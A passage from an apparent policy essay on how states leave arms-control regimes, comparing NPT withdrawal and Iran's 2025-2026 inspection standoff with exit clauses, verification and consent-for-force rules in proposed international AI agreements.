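A state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty can keep whatever it built or bought while it was a member. The standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty, so it can import reactors and train engineers under inspection, give three months' notice, and then lawfully continue its nuclear programme without inspectors.

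After North Korea left, several governments proposed closing this gap. In 2009 the Security Council's Resolution 1887 affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It urged suppliers to require in their contracts that inspection of whatever they had sold would continue if the buyer's agreement with the IAEA ended, and that the supplier could demand its equipment and material back. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the agency's inspections, wanted the Council to go further and decide in advance that a state which broke the rules and then withdrew was a threat to peace. Such a state would have to hand over sensitive material and equipment under supervision.

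These proposals are fair to a country that leaves with peaceful intentions, because it would lose only what it had received on the promise of peaceful use. But they are hard to carry out. Suppliers cannot take back a power station that has run for 20 years, and their contracts do not cover centrifuges that a country has designed and built itself. If a government refuses to return equipment, its suppliers must still either accept the refusal or use force.

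### Iran inside the treaty

Iran has not left the treaty, but it has suffered much of what a departing member would fear. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. At the time, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

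The bombing left the agency knowing much less about what remained of Iran's enrichment programme. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but that Iran has not said what happened to the enriched uranium. Inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. In November 2026 the agency reported regular traffic at the entrance to nearby tunnels, where it believes Iran keeps much of the uranium.

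A second war began on 28 February 2026 with further American and Israeli strikes. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council. In November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, and acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. So an authority that bombs a suspect may delay a weapon but have more reason to worry about whatever survived.

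When Iran's nuclear sites were bombed, what a plant could produce seems to have mattered more than whether inspectors could enter it. Iran's mission in Vienna claimed that attackers could use inspectors' information to choose targets. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) replies that openness is the surest protection against attack, and that a government with nothing to hide would let inspectors in. Openness did not protect the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which inspectors were visiting until the bombing began. But Iran did have something to explain, because it had enriched uranium far beyond civilian needs. The power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel and cannot enrich uranium, was undamaged, according to Murphy, and inspectors still visit it.

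Iranian politicians have debated leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and one member of parliament counted ten proposals to do so, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. *Khorasan*, a conservative Iranian newspaper, argued against these proposals in September 2026. 小川 (2026) summarises its argument in a Japanese press review, *ＮＰＴ離脱は「米イスラエルの思惑にはまる」とするイランメディア*. In the newspaper's view, leaving before Iran could deter an attack would reveal its intentions and give its enemies an opportunity. By staying, Iran keeps the treaty's legal protection and the support of Russia and China, while the inspectors have already lost most of their access.

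In early December 2026 Iran was still a party. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran would not readmit inspectors until the IAEA condemned the attacks, or negotiate over its nuclear programme until the war had formally ended. *Khorasan*'s argument suggests that if a global authority punished only formal exits, its members might stop cooperating but remain members in name until they were ready to defend themselves, and then leave. An authority that wanted honest notice would have to make announcing an exit safer than delaying it in this way.

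### How a member would leave the AI agreements

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows withdrawal in words close to those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but on much stricter conditions. Under Article XV, a state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the others certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. It must hand over or permanently disable every large cluster of AI chips, along with equipment such as advanced chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that these steps go beyond anything they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. They want barriers to leaving because one country's race to superintelligence could start others.

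The state would remain subject to Article XII after it left, which lets any party take "Protective Actions" against any state, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence or imminently intends to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, must follow milder measures such as sanctions. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

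Some of the limits would help a member that left peacefully. The article rules out conquest, permanent occupation and the overthrow of governments, and an attack must end once the coalition verifies that the threat has gone. Each attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. A member with strong territorial defences could reasonably hope to keep its independence even if it lost a data centre.

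But nobody has to approve an attack beforehand. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews it afterwards and can call for sanctions if it was unjustified, so either country could help judge its own attack. Scher and colleagues defend writing this power down because states will act against a threat to their survival whether or not a treaty allows it, and a written rule can at least define when force is acceptable and deter cheating. That is a fair argument for stating the limits openly, but it doesn't justify relying on one government's reading of the evidence when there is time to ask others.

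Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months because he is concerned about a different danger, that a country outside the agreement which was far behind could obtain enough chips to catch up and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members should be able to leave within that time to stay ahead of the outsider. This reasoning would change if members could reliably monitor or block the outsider's chips.

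| Agreement | Notice | What the leaver must do | After it has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | State its reasons | Full inspection ends |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | State its reasons; stay bound during any war it is in | Free of this treaty, though perhaps not of others |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Give up large chip clusters; help certify that it cannot build dangerous AI | Others may still enforce the ban by force |
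| Finke | 4 months | Point to extraordinary events | Left open |

Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and the disputes over withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties. But the naval treaty did have an exit. It bound its parties until the end of 1936, when any of them could end it if they had given two years' notice, as Japan did. It is therefore a better precedent for a fixed term during which nobody may leave than for having no exit.

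Finke does propose a fixed term of five years, after which the parties would have to agree on conditions for relaxing the limits, extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could therefore wait for the term to run out. Without a withdrawal clause, general treaty law would let a state leave earlier only in narrow cases, such as a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody had foreseen. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden chance to overtake the members might qualify.

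A worldwide authority would have no outsiders, so by Finke's reasoning its treaty would have no exit clause. Neither Finke nor Scher and colleagues designed their terms for a member fleeing a tyranny. A long notice period is dangerous for such a member, because it would have to announce its departure a year ahead and dismantle the computers that protect its networks while the authority prepared its forces.

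### Leaving the authority but not the ban

The needs of the authority and the member conflict less if the member can leave the authority's taxes, courts and elections but stay bound by its ban on catastrophic capability. The authority would then lose its main honest reason for stopping the member from leaving. Etzioni's case for overriding sovereignty to save lives would no longer apply, and Wendt's claim that secession recovers the right to make war would apply only in part.

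Austria's independence in 1955 is a rough precedent. The four powers that had occupied it since the Second World War withdrew their troops under a treaty that forbade it nuclear weapons, submarines and guided missiles. Austria governed itself freely from then on. But the ban on guided missiles, written with German rockets in mind, also covered the small missiles that other armies came to use against tanks and aircraft, so Austria went without them until around 1990. A ban can outlast the technology it was written for and weaken a country's defences without making anyone else safer.

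A departed member would also have no vote on changes to the ban. If it were bound by every change, the authority could narrow the definition of civilian AI until the member was allowed none. If it were bound only by the ban as it stood on the day it left, the same limits on training would allow more capable systems as methods improved. A middle course would bind former members only to changes that applied equally to the authority and that an independent technical panel had found necessary.

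Under such terms, a former member would be about as free as a country without nuclear weapons is today, if it kept its chips. It would be much less free under the terms that Scher and colleagues propose, because it would have to give up even the computers that ran existing models. The safety of the rest of the world would depend mostly on how well the inspections worked.

### Inspectors from neutral states

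Critics in Tehran accuse the IAEA of serving Iran's enemies. A departing member would have better grounds to make this complaint about the authority's inspectors, because they would work for the body it was leaving. Both sides might accept neutral inspectors.

Suppose 5 per cent of departing members are building weapons, and inspectors would catch about 61 per cent of them. If the inspectors find nothing, the authority can lower its estimate of the chance that a departing member is building weapons to 2 per cent, which is low enough to keep it from attacking in the first example. If the feared harm is 10,000, the inspectors would have to catch about 96 per cent. They might manage that for enrichment plants, but hardly for a small group of researchers looking for a cheaper way to train AI.

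The armistice that ended the fighting in Korea in 1953 shows how neutral inspection can fail. One side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the other chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, to check that neither Korea brought in new kinds of weapons. The Polish and Czechoslovak members obstructed inspections in the North. The American-led command expelled the inspection teams from the South in 1956, and the United States brought nuclear weapons there in 1958.

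Brazil and Argentina have done better. Since 1991 a joint agency has sent Argentines to inspect Brazilian nuclear plants and Brazilians to inspect Argentine ones, and the IAEA also takes part. In 2004 Brazil hid the design of its centrifuges behind screens, and inspectors measured what went in and came out. A departing member could use similar methods to show that it was not making bomb material while keeping the site's defences secret. The site's location would still be hard to conceal, so neutral inspectors could not fully remove the member's fear that the authority would bomb whatever they visited.

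Under a worldwide authority, there may be no neutral states. Countries that had already left would be the closest to neutral, but they might be too sympathetic to the newest leaver. Scher and colleagues offer a usable alternative for suspected sites inside the agreement, in which inspectors approved by both the accuser and the accused get access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to agree to each inspection and would see every result. A member leaving because it feared one of those two countries could not accept that.

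### Dangerous plant in third countries

A member that has no enrichment plant or large training centre on its own soil cannot use one for a breakout. It can own a share of a plant abroad instead. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 under its nuclear deal. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reports that in October 2026 Iran was considering a Russian offer to hold its uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

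A departing member's freedom depends on what it can store. It can stockpile reactor fuel but not computing. But it could train models abroad and run them at home. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. A data centre with slow cables could therefore run models that support a member's hospitals and translate intercepted messages, but it could hardly train a new frontier model. Better training methods might remove this limit, and someone would have to check that nobody had installed faster cables.

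The host country also matters. Scher and colleagues mention moving AI infrastructure abroad so that others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The more a member depended on a plant held this way, the less free it would be to leave. A host that promised to keep serving a former member would make leaving easier, but if that host belonged to the authority, it might not be able to keep the promise. The other members would also have to worry that a friendly host might give the plant's products to the former member. Splitting the work between two hosts, one trusted by each side, would reduce both risks at some expense.

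### Several consents before force

Requiring several governments to agree before anyone attacks protects a member that leaves peacefully from one government's mistake or malice, but it can also protect a real breakout. Suppose five governments judge the evidence independently, each with a 20 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a peaceful member and an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real breakout.

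| Consents needed | Chance of attacking a peaceful leaver | Chance of acting against a real breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 67 per cent | 99.97 per cent |
| Three of five | 6 per cent | 94 per cent |
| All five | 0.03 per cent | 33 per cent |

Article XII resembles the first row, although few parties have the means to attack. The Security Council is closer to the last row. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that a binding decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the Council is unlikely to act on Iran's referral while Russia and China object. Israel and the United States bombed Iran without the Council's approval, so the veto did not prevent an attack.

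A majority rule looks much better than either extreme, but real governments do not judge independently, because they rely on the same inspectors and satellites, and often on the strongest government's intelligence. If all five trusted the same mistaken report, requiring three signatures would protect no better than requiring one. The rule would work better if some of the governments had their own sources and none stood to gain from the member's return.

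It also has to work quickly. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, and a site must open within 24 hours of the council ordering an inspection. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that governments will wait before acting. Building a large data centre takes much longer than a week, but a country that already had one could do a lot in that time. A country could also move a stock of highly enriched uranium overnight.

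The authority could require fewer consents for a strike on a single site than for an invasion. If suspicion has reached 10 per cent and the feared harm is 1,000, the authority in the model gains 100 by invading (half of 200) and loses 60, so it invades. If it can first destroy the suspected plant and remove nine-tenths of the danger, it gains only 55 by invading, which is less than it loses, so it stays out. A departing member may therefore be safer if the authority can reach its most suspicious sites from the air. Air defences strong enough to close the country's whole airspace would protect those sites too, and could leave the authority with no way to stop a suspected weapon except to occupy the country.
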